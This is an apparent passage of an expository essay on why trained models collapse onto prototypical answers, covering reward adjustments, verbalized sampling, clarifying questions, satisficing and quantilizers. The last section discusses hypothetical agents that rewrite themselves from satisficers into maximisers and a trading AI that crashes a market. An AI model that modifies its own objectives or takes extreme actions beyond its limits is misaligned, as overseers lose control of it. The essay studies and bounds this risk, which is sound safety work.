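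The argument that maximising fit returns the prototype is strongest when rewards differ. If all good answers earn the same reward, the target distribution is as varied as the reference model's own good answers, so it is narrow only if the reference model already strongly favoured one of them.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adjusts the rewards so that the target is no longer narrow. It works in three steps:

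1. Set a threshold for what counts as a good answer.
2. Among the good answers, find the one that the reference model considers most probable. Call it z.
3. Give every good answer y the reward R(z) + β × ln[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)], and leave the other rewards alone.

A good answer that has a low probability under the reference model gets a bonus that exactly cancels its disadvantage. In the bird example, the penguin's bonus is 0.01 × ln 8, or about 0.021, the extra reward that made its share equal to the robin's in the table. With the right bonus for each bird, all five have a 20% share.

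To test this, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number. Under ordinary training, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers, at every penalty strength tried. With MARA, many runs produced both about equally often.

The results on open-ended requests are more modest. On a set of creative prompts, the base model gave 4.01 distinct kinds of answer on average. Models trained with two ordinary methods gave 3.96 and 3.88, and those trained with MARA gave 4.14 with the reverse penalty and 4.62 with the forward one. Each figure is uncertain by about 0.25, so only the last looks like a real improvement. The MARA models also scored higher with a reward model not used in training. But a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning fell from 0.220 for the base model to between 0.186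 and 0.193 for all the trained models, including those trained with MARA. In drug design, where the task was to find as many different high-scoring molecules as possible, MARA found 4% to 12% more than the standard method.

MARA equalises the probabilities of whole token sequences, not of ideas. If one joke has a thousand acceptable wordings and another has ten, a model that matched MARA's target perfectly would produce the first joke a hundred times as often. The bonus also removes the reference model's influence above the threshold, so a strange text that wrongly passes the threshold becomes as likely as a good one.

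### How training can break a tie

The optimum doesn't fully explain the results of the experiment with 1 and 2. Both numbers earned the same reward, so a model that reached the optimum would have kept the reference model's ratio between them. Most of the runs that collapsed settled on 1, which the reference model preferred, but apparently not all did. Something in the training process must have pushed these runs toward one number or the other.

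Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a feedback loop. A model that maximises its average reward learns from the answers it happens to give, so it gets more practice at the common ones. In a simplified setting with no penalty, they show that the ratio between the probabilities of two answers changes at this rate:

d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

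Here a is an answer's advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward. If two good answers have the same positive advantage, the more common one's lead in probability grows.

For example, suppose a model gives one right answer 40% of the time, another right answer 30% and a wrong answer 30%. Right answers earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0. If training follows the equation exactly, then when the wrong answer has fallen to 4%, the right answers are at 62% and 34%. When it has fallen to 0.03%, they are at 90% and 10%.

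This takes a long time, because the advantages shrink as the wrong answer disappears. If every answer already earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the equation predicts no change, so collapse isn't quite as inevitable as Sinha and colleagues suggest. They also claim that the equation holds with or without a penalty, but a penalty adds its own term to the training signal, which pulls equally good answers back towards their old ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues are best read as describing where penalised training would end if it finished, and Sinha and colleagues as describing a force that acts along the way. That force could matter more when the penalty is weak and training stops early.

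Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each answer's reward by its current probability. An answer that comes up twice as often then gets half the reward each time, so being common no longer helps it. In the simplified setting, the answers' probabilities settle in proportion to their undivided rewards, so five equally good birds would each get 20%.

The test used three kinds of puzzle with many valid solutions and measured the share of those solutions that the trained model eventually found.

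| Puzzle | Ordinary training | Rewards divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| 3D block structures | 32% | 90% |
| Logical rules | 10% | 61% |

The ordinary training included a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the penalty alone was not enough to keep the variety. The improvement is large but depends on the settings. For the causal graphs, 44% was the best result from 15 combinations of settings, and the smallest groups of samples gave only 18%.

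The method also needs each answer's probability, which it estimates by counting repeats within a group of samples. *MIPS* (2026), which proposes a different estimate, points out that this fails when answers rarely repeat. With 16 samples, an answer that appears once gets an estimated probability of 1/16, whether its true probability is one in a thousand or one in a million. Almost any two essays differ somewhere, so all the essays in a group would get the same correction, and it would have no effect.

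### A reward for sounding familiar

So far the differences in reward could favour any answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that they systematically favour familiar ones, because people tend to prefer text that is easy to process and sounds like what they have read before. They write the reward as:

R(y) = R_true(y) + α × ln π_ref(y) + noise

R_true is how good the answer really is, and α measures the preference for text that the reference model finds probable. Substituting this into the optimum gives:

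G(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(R_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so their relative probabilities follow the sharpening formula from the five-bird example. Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, which shifts probability among these answers toward the more familiar ones.

To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used a public set of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. Within these pairs, the answer to which a base model gave the higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

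This is good evidence that raters tend to prefer familiar text, but weaker evidence that they prefer it only because it is familiar. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may also be more probable, so some of the measured preference may be for quality.

The estimates also can't go straight into the formula for γ, because Zhang and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens. For answers of n tokens, the exponent therefore becomes 1 + α/(nβ). The rewards must also be on the scale for which the developers chose β.

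A reference model might give one of two equally good 100-token answers 22,000 times the probability of the other, an average difference of only 0.1 per token in log-probability. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.01, the naive exponent of 58 would turn that ratio into more than 10²⁵⁰, while the corrected exponent of 1.57 gives about 6.6 million. The bias is still substantial, but for long answers it is much smaller than the published formula seems to imply. If answers differ in length, no single exponent describes the bias.

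### Asking for several answers at once

If training has sharpened the distribution over single jokes, a user can ask for a list instead. In Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for, say, five jokes about coffee together with their probabilities. Even a model that always gave its most probable reply would have to return a list, and a probable list of five jokes contains five different ones. Zhang and colleagues also argue that mentioning probabilities prompts the model to reproduce the range of jokes it learned from its original training text.

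The experiment compared three ways of requesting poems, stories and jokes. The automatic score in the table is 100% minus the average similarity between the embeddings of the answers. The human ratings run from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One answer at a time | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, automatic score | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories, automatic score | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
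| Jokes, automatic score | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

By the automatic score, verbalized sampling made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from separate requests, but much of the gain comes from asking for a list. For jokes, a list without probabilities accounts for about 90% of the improvement by either measure. The probabilities seem to matter more for poems and stories, where people saw little extra variety in the lists without them. Smaller models also wrote somewhat worse when asked for a list with probabilities, though the drop was smaller for larger models.

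A further test used the poem task to follow one family of models through each stage of training. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With single requests, the score fell to 20.8% after training on example answers and to 10.8%, about a quarter of the base model's score, after preference training. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at around 30%, about two thirds of the base model's score. So the model could still produce a good deal of the variety that it no longer showed by default. These fractions come from one family and one task, and may well be different elsewhere.

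### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

An independent study, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026), supports the idea that a model can describe a range of answers better than it can produce that range. Asked to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, GPT-4o chose A in all 200 calls. Asked to pick a random whole number from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78% of calls.

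Error here is the share of probability that would have to move to correct the model's distribution. Across five tasks, eight ways of asking for one draw at a time gave average errors between 0.43 and 0.52, while asking the model to state the distribution gave 0.03. Stating the distribution is an easier task, though, because these prompts already give it and the model mostly has to repeat it.

A comparison with real opinion surveys is more informative. Researchers sometimes use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents by describing a different person in each request. Jang and colleagues did this for 100 survey questions and compared the results with real respondents' answers. The error was 0.46. Asking for the distribution of answers in a single request reduced the error to 0.22, about the same as verbalized sampling. More than a fifth of the probability was still on the wrong answers,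 so a described distribution isn't a reliable substitute for a real sample.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each token more random, doesn't help much. A temperature of T raises the token probabilities to the power 1/T, so it can undo some sharpening. But on some tasks GPT-4o gave its first choice more than a million times the probability of its second. Restoring a 70 to 30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and users can set it no higher than 2.

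Jang and colleagues also found that preference training can't be the only cause. In OLMo-2, a family of models whose developers released every training stage, the average error rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after training on automatically checked rewards. In a Mistral model, whose published training included example answers but no preference stage, it rose from 0.20 to 0.45. Typicality bias in preference ratings can't explain the Mistral result, although the example answers could be narrow for other reasons. More training on ordinary text didn't have this effect. A Qwen model trained on trillions of extra tokens, many of them code, was slightly better at drawing samples than its base model.

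### How alike the answers are

In the best-known large measurement, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. They sampled at temperature 1 and excluded the least probable tokens at each step, which sharpens the distribution slightly. The average similarity between the embeddings of a model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, and two models from the same company gave an identical motto for a social media page. Using several models therefore adds less variety than one might expect.

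Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so a similarity of 0.8 is less remarkable than it looks beside the 0.1 to 0.2 scored by answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and found that pairs expressing different ideas already had a typical similarity of about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs were above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains, but less than the original comparison suggested. In the current version of *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that unrelated answers are not a matched baseline.

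Schaeffer and colleagues then ran their own test on 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model wrote 50 metaphors about each of 12 topics. The average similarity within a model was 0.805, close to the earlier result. For time, they also counted what each metaphor compared it to, which avoids the problems with embeddings. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, a sculptor in 18% and a pickpocket in 16%. Some answers contained several metaphors, so the shares total more than 100%. Of the answers with only one metaphor, 85% used the river. Time was one of the least varied topics, so these figures shouldn't be taken as typical.

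Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose, reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise by a statistically significant amount, and many more answers were too unusual to classify.

None of these measurements shows how varied people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a faithful sample of human metaphors might also contain many rivers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three of the prompts, but left them out of the comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

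## When the prototype is the right answer, and what a fair sample would be

Returning the standard example can be sensible, given how people use words and what makes a good guess. Someone who asks for "a bird" usually has little reason to object to a robin.

### What people leave unsaid

Speech is slow. Levinson (2024), in *The Dark Matter of Pragmatics*, puts the maximum for English at about 96 bits per second and the measured average across languages at about 39, yet people easily understand a recording played at three times normal speed. Speakers therefore leave a lot out and rely on listeners to fill it in. He thinks they share rules of thumb for this, including "Simple form suggests normal extension", where the extension of an expression is the set of things it applies to. If somebody says "She opened the door", listeners assume she turned the handle and pushed. "She caused the door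 to open" suggests she did it some other way.

Green's review of Levinson's earlier book *Presumptive Meanings* repeats Levinson's example of a blue pyramid on a red cube. A listener may assume that the pyramid has the usual shape and rests directly on the cube, although the description would also fit a squashed pyramid on a book on the cube. The linguist Laurence Horn has a similar theory. His *Economy and Redundancy in a Dualistic Model of Natural Language* builds on Hermann Paul's century-old observation that people use more or fewer words according to need.

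On this view, "a bird" normally conveys a robin, and anyone who wanted a penguin would have said so. But "a robin" is as short as "a bird", so someone who specifically wanted a robin could have said that too. The argument is incomplete without a reason why leaving out the species is stronger evidence against a penguin than against a robin.

Rational speech act models supply one. They treat a speaker and a listener as reasoning about each other's choices, and a simple version works as follows for the five birds:

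1. A listener who takes "a bird" literally guesses each species in proportion to its share, so the guess is a robin 40% of the time and a penguin 5% of the time.
2. The speaker chooses between "a bird" and the exact name in proportion to how often each would lead this listener to the right species. Someone with a robin in mind says "a bird" 0.40/1.40 of the time, or 29%. For a penguin it is 0.05/1.05, or 5%.
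3. A more thoughtful listener knows this and applies Bayes' rule. The probability of each species is now proportional to p × p/(1 + p), where p is its original share.

The robin's probability rises to 53% and the penguin's falls to 1.1%. This is close to sharpening with an exponent of 2, which gives 56% and 0.9%. The speaker can safely leave out "robin" because the listener is fairly likely to guess it anyway.

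I think this is the best argument for favouring the standard example, but it doesn't justify maximising, because the thoughtful listener still expects some other bird 47% of the time. Caption writers may also choose their words this way, as the yellow bananas suggest. If so, the pictures captioned "a bird" are already 53% robins, and the output of a system that samples them faithfully already reflects the pragmatic inference. Sharpening those shares again with an exponent of 2 would raise the robin's share to 71%, and the way people talk doesn't justify that increase.

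Levinson's rule is also about a *set* of normal cases, and an eagle is a normal bird. If we exclude only the ostrich and the penguin from the example, the description still leaves about 1.5 of its original 2 bits undecided. Many features also have no normal value. People expect a bird to have two wings, but they don't expect it to face any particular way.

The inference is weak in other ways too. A few extra words can cancel it, as in "a bird, any bird at all", and so can context, such as a request for a poster about Antarctica. According to Green, when Levinson's three kinds of inference conflict, he gives the inference to the normal case the lowest priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics* reports no consensus on what properties default interpretations have. People also differ in how they respond to wording. In Ryzhova's doctoral dissertation,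 some people consistently inferred from a redundant remark that something unusual was going on, while others struggled to explain the remark or didn't react to the redundancy at all.

Sometimes a speaker wants something unusual but doesn't know how to say so. Someone who wants a hoopoe and has forgotten its name may well type "a bird". Levinson describes a far more serious case, the 1990 crash of Avianca Flight 052 near New York. The co-pilot repeatedly told controllers that the plane needed priority and was running out of fuel, but the crew never used the word "emergency". The controllers assumed that the situation wasn't critical, and 73 people died. "They would have said so" is a good rule on average, but how far to rely on it should depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

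### One guess or several

Suppose each user has one species in mind, the wishes follow the same shares as the collection, and only an exact match counts. If the system returns species x with frequency r(x), the chance of a match is:

Σ r(x) × p(x|d)

However the answer is randomised, the chance of a match is a weighted average of the shares, so it can't exceed the largest share. Always returning the robin reaches that maximum, 40%. Sampling in proportion to the shares gives a match only 28.5% of the time, because it often offers a sparrow to someone who wanted a robin.

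That changes once the system can offer more than one picture. The table shows how often at least one of them matches.

| Pictures offered | Robin every time | Independent random draws | Different species, commonest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 28.5% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 47% | 70% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | 85% |
| 4 | 40% | 69% | 95% |

A second picture of a robin adds nothing to the first, so random draws do better than repeating the robin once there are two pictures. Pictures deliberately chosen to differ do much better than either, because none is a repeat. Needing several outputs is therefore a reason to avoid repetition, and sampling is only a rough way to do that.

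The best answer also depends on how much people value near misses. Suppose 40% of users want a robin, and 20% each want a mallard, a teal and a pintail, which are all ducks. If someone who wanted one kind of duck gets 60% of the value from another, a mallard is worth 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.44 on average, and a robin is worth 0.40. The best single answer is now a duck, although twice as many people want a robin as want any one kind of duck. A duck wins because it is similar to what many other users want, much as Eikema and Aziz chose the translation most similar to the others. The system should still give everyone the same answer.

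Sampling for variety also loses less when near misses have value. In the five-bird example, sampling gets 11.5 percentage points fewer exact matches than always returning the robin. If any wrong bird is worth 90% as much as the right one, the average loss is only a tenth of that, just over one point, and even a slight preference for variety would outweigh it. For most casual requests, this seems closer to the truth than counting only exact matches, since few people who type "a bird" would reject a sparrow.

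Some users want to be surprised, and for them the most predictable output has the least value. The coffee pun that is the best guess for a stranger is a bad choice once that person has heard it, but a system that treats every request as the first will keep offering it.

### One default for millions of people

A human illustrator who always draws robins has little effect on what the public thinks birds look like, but a system that does the same while answering a million requests a day could have a much larger effect.

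If the wishes follow the usual shares, always returning the robin satisfies 400,000 of those million people and sampling satisfies 285,000, so the robin is still the better choice by a simple count. Always returning it fails all 50,000 people who wanted a penguin, but sampling satisfies only 2,500 of them and fails 240,000 people who wanted a robin. The system could serve the minority better by asking people which bird they want.

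The stronger objection is about effects that appear only across many requests. People who see the same picture everywhere may come to expect it, and the public could lose a good deal from this even though each user loses very little. Switching products may not help much, since Jiang and colleagues found that different companies' language models gave similar answers.

The outputs can also become training data. Suppose a system sharpens its data with an exponent of 1.25, and its outputs replace the data for the next system, which does the same. After three rounds the total exponent is 1.25³, or about 1.95, and the robin's share has risen from 40% to about 55%. Real training sets keep plenty of older material, so the drift should be slower, but each round still adds to it.

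There seems to be little direct evidence on whether users prefer typical or varied outputs. The preference ratings used to train language models favour familiar text, but raters who compare two answers side by side don't see the same metaphor recur across dozens of answers. A better test would have the same people use each kind of system for weeks.

### A fair sample of which birds?

The obvious alternative to returning the prototype is to sample fairly from everything the description allows. This requires someone to choose the probabilities, because the description defines only the set of possibilities. For birds, that choice greatly affects the sample.

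*Global abundance estimates for 9,700 bird species* (Callaghan, Nakagawa and Cornwell, 2021) combines expert counts of 724 species with birdwatchers' records to estimate the populations of about 92% of all living bird species. Its central estimate is about 50 billion birds. The most numerous species were the house sparrow (1.6 billion), the European starling (1.3 billion) and the ring-billed gull (1.2 billion), and no robin was in the top ten. There were 1,180 species with fewer than 5,000 birds each.

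We can use these figures to work out what random samples of a thousand or a million would look like if each species, or each living bird, had an equal chance of being drawn.

| | Equal chance for each species | Equal chance for each bird |
|---|---|---|
| House sparrow | 0.01% | 3.2% |
| Ten most numerous species together | 0.1% | 20% |
| 1,180 species with fewer than 5,000 birds each | 12% | under 0.012% |

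If every species were equally likely to be chosen, about one picture in eight would show a bird so rare that few people have ever seen it. Fewer than one in 8,000 would if every individual bird were equally likely to be chosen. Both procedures can reasonably be called fair, but their rates for these rare birds differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

Each procedure also depends on further choices. *How Many Kinds of Birds Are There and Why Does It Matter?* (Barrowclough, Cracraft and colleagues, 2016) argues that the usual lists seriously undercount bird diversity because ornithologists define species too broadly. If they split one species into two, those birds become twice as likely to appear in a draw by species, although the birds themselves haven't changed. In a draw by individual, the top ten excludes farmed chickens, which would otherwise come first.

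The numbers are also uncertain. The 50 billion is a median, and Callaghan and colleagues put the mean of the same distribution at 428 billion. *Difficulties in summing log-normal distributions for abundance and potential solutions* uses their data to show that the total depends on how one adds up the uncertain estimates for each species. These uncertainties would not close a thousandfold gap.

An image generator instead learns from photographs, so its shares depend on which birds people photograph and put online. Callaghan and colleagues adjusted the birdwatchers' records for body size, colour, flock size and threat status, because these probably affect how easily people detect a bird. Photographers probably have similar biases, and they also prefer attractive birds and live near only some species. A faithful sample of p(x|d) would copy all these biases, along with whatever the captions leave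 out. For pictures of people, it would copy the stereotypes in the data.

Giving every acceptable picture an equal chance would be a very poor way to sample, even though it sounds neutral. For each clean picture of a robin, there are vastly more pictures of the same robin covered in random speckle but still recognisable, so nearly every draw would be one of the speckled pictures.

No distribution is neutral, so the choice of which one to sample from has to depend on the purpose. An editor filling a field guide might want each species once, while someone painting a realistic garden wants the birds that live there. For a system answering requests, the most relevant distribution is probably what people want when they type "a bird", which no collection of photographs records directly.

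This problem affects the argument for returning the prototype just as much. The robin was the best guess only because the example assumed that 40% of users wanted one. If the collection misrepresents what people want, a system that maximises commonness returns the wrong bird every time, while a sampler returns it only some of the time. So uncertainty about the distribution is a reason not to always return its most common item.

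### Asking a question

A system can avoid guessing by asking the user. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the improvement that its answer makes possible. Leaving out the conversation so far, their formula is:

V(a) = E_o[ max_y E(U(y) | a, o) ] − max_y E(U(y))

Here a is the question, o is the answer, y is an output and U(y) is its value to the user. The first part is the best result the system can expect once it has the answer, averaged over the possible answers, and the second is the best it can expect without asking.

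If only an exact match counts, the system returns the right one of the five birds 40% of the time without asking anything. Asking "Which species?" raises this to 100%. Asking "Is it a robin?" raises it to 70%, because the system returns a robin after a yes and a sparrow after a no. Asking "Is it a penguin?" adds only 5 points, so it isn't worth asking if answering annoys the user as much as losing 10 points would. For someone who would be happy with any bird, no question is worth asking, because it would annoy them without improving the result.

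The value also depends on the purpose of the picture. Pranav M R and colleagues give the example of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what they are eating or what wood the table is made of. The food would usually matter more, but not if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

*Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built on similar principles. A language model lists what might appear in the picture, with a probability and an importance score for each item. For one breakfast prompt, it gave a 35% chance that the picture would include a fork and a 9% chance that the food would be American. The system then asks the user about details that are both uncertain and important, and offers likely answers to choose from. The importance scores are the same for every user. Hahn and colleagues acknowledge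 that this is a simplification, and the furniture catalogue is a case where it would matter.

In a study of 550 pairs of prompts and images, people preferred the pictures made after clarifying questions to those made from the original prompt in more than 80% of cases. Over 90% of participants also expected such questions to be helpful, though they might not like answering them every day. The comparison shows that extra information helps, but not whether people would have preferred a varied set of pictures with no questions.

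Pranav M R and colleagues trained a language model to ask better questions. They split detailed image captions into separate details, hid some of them and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. A second language model played the user and answered only what it was asked. They rewarded the first model for the share of hidden details it recovered. In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, this training helped users match a reference picture significantly better, with fewer questions and in less time.

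Both research groups tested questions against a target picture, so there was always a right answer. Real users may have no picture in mind, and then asking which way the bird should face forces them to invent a preference. The training also hid important details more often than minor ones. By contrast, Levinson's rule predicts that people will mostly leave out what is normal and mention anything important that isn't. But the human participants wrote their own requests, so the improvement didn't depend on the artificial ones.

 

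Clarifying questions are more useful in engineering drawing than in drawing a bird. Most people who want a bird will accept a standard robin, but a hole of standard diameter won't suit a bolt of another size. *Clarify Before You Draw* (2026) trains a system to ask about missing or contradictory dimensions. The paper uses a language model to play the users, because real users' behaviour varies a great deal and is expensive to collect.

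### Offering several, or saying more

Offering a varied set of pictures saves the user from answering questions, but it takes more computation and the user has to spend time looking through them. The designer also has to decide what should vary. Four species in the same pose don't help someone who wanted a robin in flight, and ten undecided features with two values each already give 1,024 combinations.

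Users can also write longer descriptions. Specifying the species takes only one more word, but specifying everything is impossible in practice. A picture 256 pixels square has 196,608 colour values, or about 1.6 million bits at eight bits each. At Levinson's average rate of 39 bits per second, dictating it would take about 11 hours. Compression would shorten this a great deal, but few people would want to dictate even the compressed version. Pranav M R and colleagues compare the problem to Borges's story of a map as large as the empire it depicts. They argue that a good prompt contains what matters and leaves out the rest, so the usual mistake is to leave out the wrong things.

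Software can lengthen the prompt for the user. Hahn and colleagues cite a human study by Datta and colleagues in which automatic prompt expansion increased users' satisfaction. The user does no extra work, but the images depend on which details the program adds. If a language model rewrites "a bird" and nearly always picks a robin, the image generator will nearly always draw robins, however faithfully it samples.

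## Satisficing and quantilization: stopping short of the maximum

Another way to avoid returning the robin every time is to stop searching before reaching the best match. The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people often do this, and the AI researcher Jessica Taylor later developed a version with a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee limits the damage from a faulty score, which is a different problem from getting the same result every time.

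### Good enough

Economists in the 1950s usually assumed that a rational person compares all the options and takes the best one. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), objected that there was no evidence that people could do these calculations in complicated situations. He suggested that people instead set an "aspiration level" and accept an option that reaches it. A year later he called this behaviour "satisficing".

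In one of Simon's examples, a homeowner considers $15,000 an acceptable price and takes the first offer above it. An offer of $25,000 would be better than one of $16,000, but the owner may have to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. Chess players can also save a lot of work by looking for a good move instead of the best one. Simon estimated that 16 moves in the middle of a game could be played in about 10²⁴ ways. By looking only for clearly winning positions, he cut the number of sequences to consider to fewer than 100 in each of the two positions he tried.

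A threshold doesn't guarantee that an acceptable option exists or that there is only one, as Simon acknowledged. In the house sale, the order of the offers determines which one the owner takes. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate usually plays it without looking for another, but Simon had no theory of which one the player would find first. The five-bird example had the same gap, since a passing score of 0.10 allowed four species but didn't specify how often to return each.

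Simon expected people to raise their standards when they easily find acceptable options and lower them when they struggle. He noted that this would tend to make the acceptable solution nearly unique. In the bird example, a system that kept raising its passing score would eventually accept only robins, as a maximiser does.

A threshold can even result from maximising. Simon showed that the homeowner gets the highest average price by refusing any offer below what they can expect from waiting. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the owner must accept the last one. With one more offer to come, the best threshold is $15,000. With two it is $16,250, and with ten it is about $18,600. So a sensible satisficer becomes very selective when looking further is easy.

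### Picking among equals

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking in 1977. People choose when they have a reason to prefer one option, and pick when they have no preference but still have to take something, such as one of several identical tins of soup.

A system that receives the description "a bird" has to pick the species, the pose and everything else the words leave open. Having no reason to prefer an option doesn't make its choice random, because a program may always take the first acceptable picture on a list. Tossing a coin would prevent this when there are two equal options, but with many kinds of bird, somebody still has to decide how probable each one should be.

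### Why a satisficer may act like a maximiser

The gap matters more for an agent that can act in the world. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong considers an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. Utility measures how much the agent values an outcome, and expected utility is its average over the possible outcomes. If utility is the number of paperclips made and the set level is nine, the agent is content once it is 90% sure it has made ten.

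Armstrong argues that a maximiser with the same utility function will do at least as well as a satisficer. If the satisficer can rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser may therefore be an easy way to reach its target.

Armstrong added a reader's example to the argument. A satisficer with a target of nine paperclips enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so before the toss she expects an average of 8.5, below her target. A maximiser would wait for the ten and expect an average of nine, so she can reach her target by turning herself into a maximiser.

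Other readers replied that this depends on how a satisficer is defined. If paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing to her, she gains nothing by changing. Armstrong answered that this agent is already a maximiser of a utility that stops rising at nine paperclips.

The two definitions can lead to very different behaviour. A one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips yields ten on average, so it would satisfy an agent that only checks whether the average reaches nine. An agent with capped utility would much rather have nine paperclips for certain.

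Another reader asked why an agent that already meets its target would change at all. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would also meet the target. That is true, but it shows only that the agent could make the change and still meet the threshold, not how likely it is to do so. His conclusion that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers is therefore too strong. The argument does show that a threshold alone offers no protection, since extreme actions can meet it as well as mild ones.

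Later "aspiration-based" designs give the agent a target to hit, such as an average score of exactly 50, instead of a minimum to reach. This rules out maximising the score, but an agent could still average 50 by tossing a coin between an action that scores 0 and one that scores 100. These designs therefore add criteria for choosing among the many ways of hitting the target, such as making the result predictable or changing the surroundings as little as possible.

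### The quantilizer and its guarantee

Taylor specifies how the agent picks. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of her work, gives the example of an AI system that has to make money on the stock market. A maximiser might cause a crash if its utility function doesn't account for crashes. A quantilizer instead picks an action at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a base distribution, which might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them.

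It works as follows:

1. Rank all the outputs by score.
2. Starting from the top, add up their base probabilities p(x) until the total reaches q. The score at that point is the threshold.
3. Return each output above the threshold with probability p(x)/q.
4. Divide any remaining probability among the outputs exactly at the threshold.

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), makes the division in step 4 proportional to the base probabilities. No output is then more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. Outputs above the threshold meet this limit because step 3 gives each of them p(x)/q. If their total base probability is A, the tied outputs share the remaining 1 − A/q, or (q − A)/q. The tied outputs have a total base probability T of at least q − A, since otherwise the count in step 2 would have continued past them. So together they get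 at most T/q, and because the division is proportional, each gets at most p(x)/q.

The limit on harm follows in one line. If h(x) is the harm that output x does, and is never negative, then:

Σ Q(x) h(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(x) h(x)

where Q(x) is the quantilizer's probability of returning x. A 10% quantilizer therefore does at most 10 times as much harm on average as the base distribution, and a 1% quantilizer at most 100 times as much. Nobody needs to know which outputs are harmful for this to hold.

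Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on harm gets a higher average score. To guarantee that limit, a rule must give each output x a probability of at most p(x)/q, because all the harm might be in that output. Under this cap, a rule gets the highest average score by giving the best output as much probability as allowed, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one, which is what a quantilizer does.

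A quantilizer is, in effect, a satisficer that draws its options at random from the base distribution and sets its threshold so that a fixed share of them pass. In the earlier bird example, the system with a passing score of 0.10 and birds arriving at random was a 95% quantilizer, and it returned the robin 42% of the time.

### One defective output in a thousand

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely outputs with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. The top-scoring one is defective and does harm worth 1,000 points, which the score doesn't include.

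| Rule | Average score | Chance of the defective output | Average score minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 50 | 0.1% | 49 |
| 20% quantilizer | 90 | 0.5% | 85 |
| 5% quantilizer | 97.5 | 2% | 77.5 |
| 1% quantilizer | 99.5 | 10% | −0.5 |
| Maximising | 100 | 100% | −900 |

The average score keeps rising as q falls, so anyone who looked only at the score would keep lowering q. The true value, however, is highest at a q of about 14% and falls as q is lowered further. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, warns that lowering q seems to improve performance while adding risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. The best q in this example depends on how much harm the base distribution does, which a designer may not know.

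A simpler and more common rule is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest score. It can return an output x only if x comes up in one of the n draws, which has probability at most n × p(x). Best-of-20 therefore has the same guarantee as a 5% quantilizer. In the example, the defective output has the highest score, so best-of-20 returns it whenever it comes up in the 20 draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999²⁰, or 1.98%.

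Best-of-20 has a lower average score, about 95, because 36% of the time none of its 20 draws is in the top 5%. A program can get closer to a true quantilizer by drawing 1,000 outputs and returning one of the best 50 at random. This keeps the same limit. Either way, a smaller q takes more computation, since even the crudest version of a 1% quantilizer needs 100 draws.

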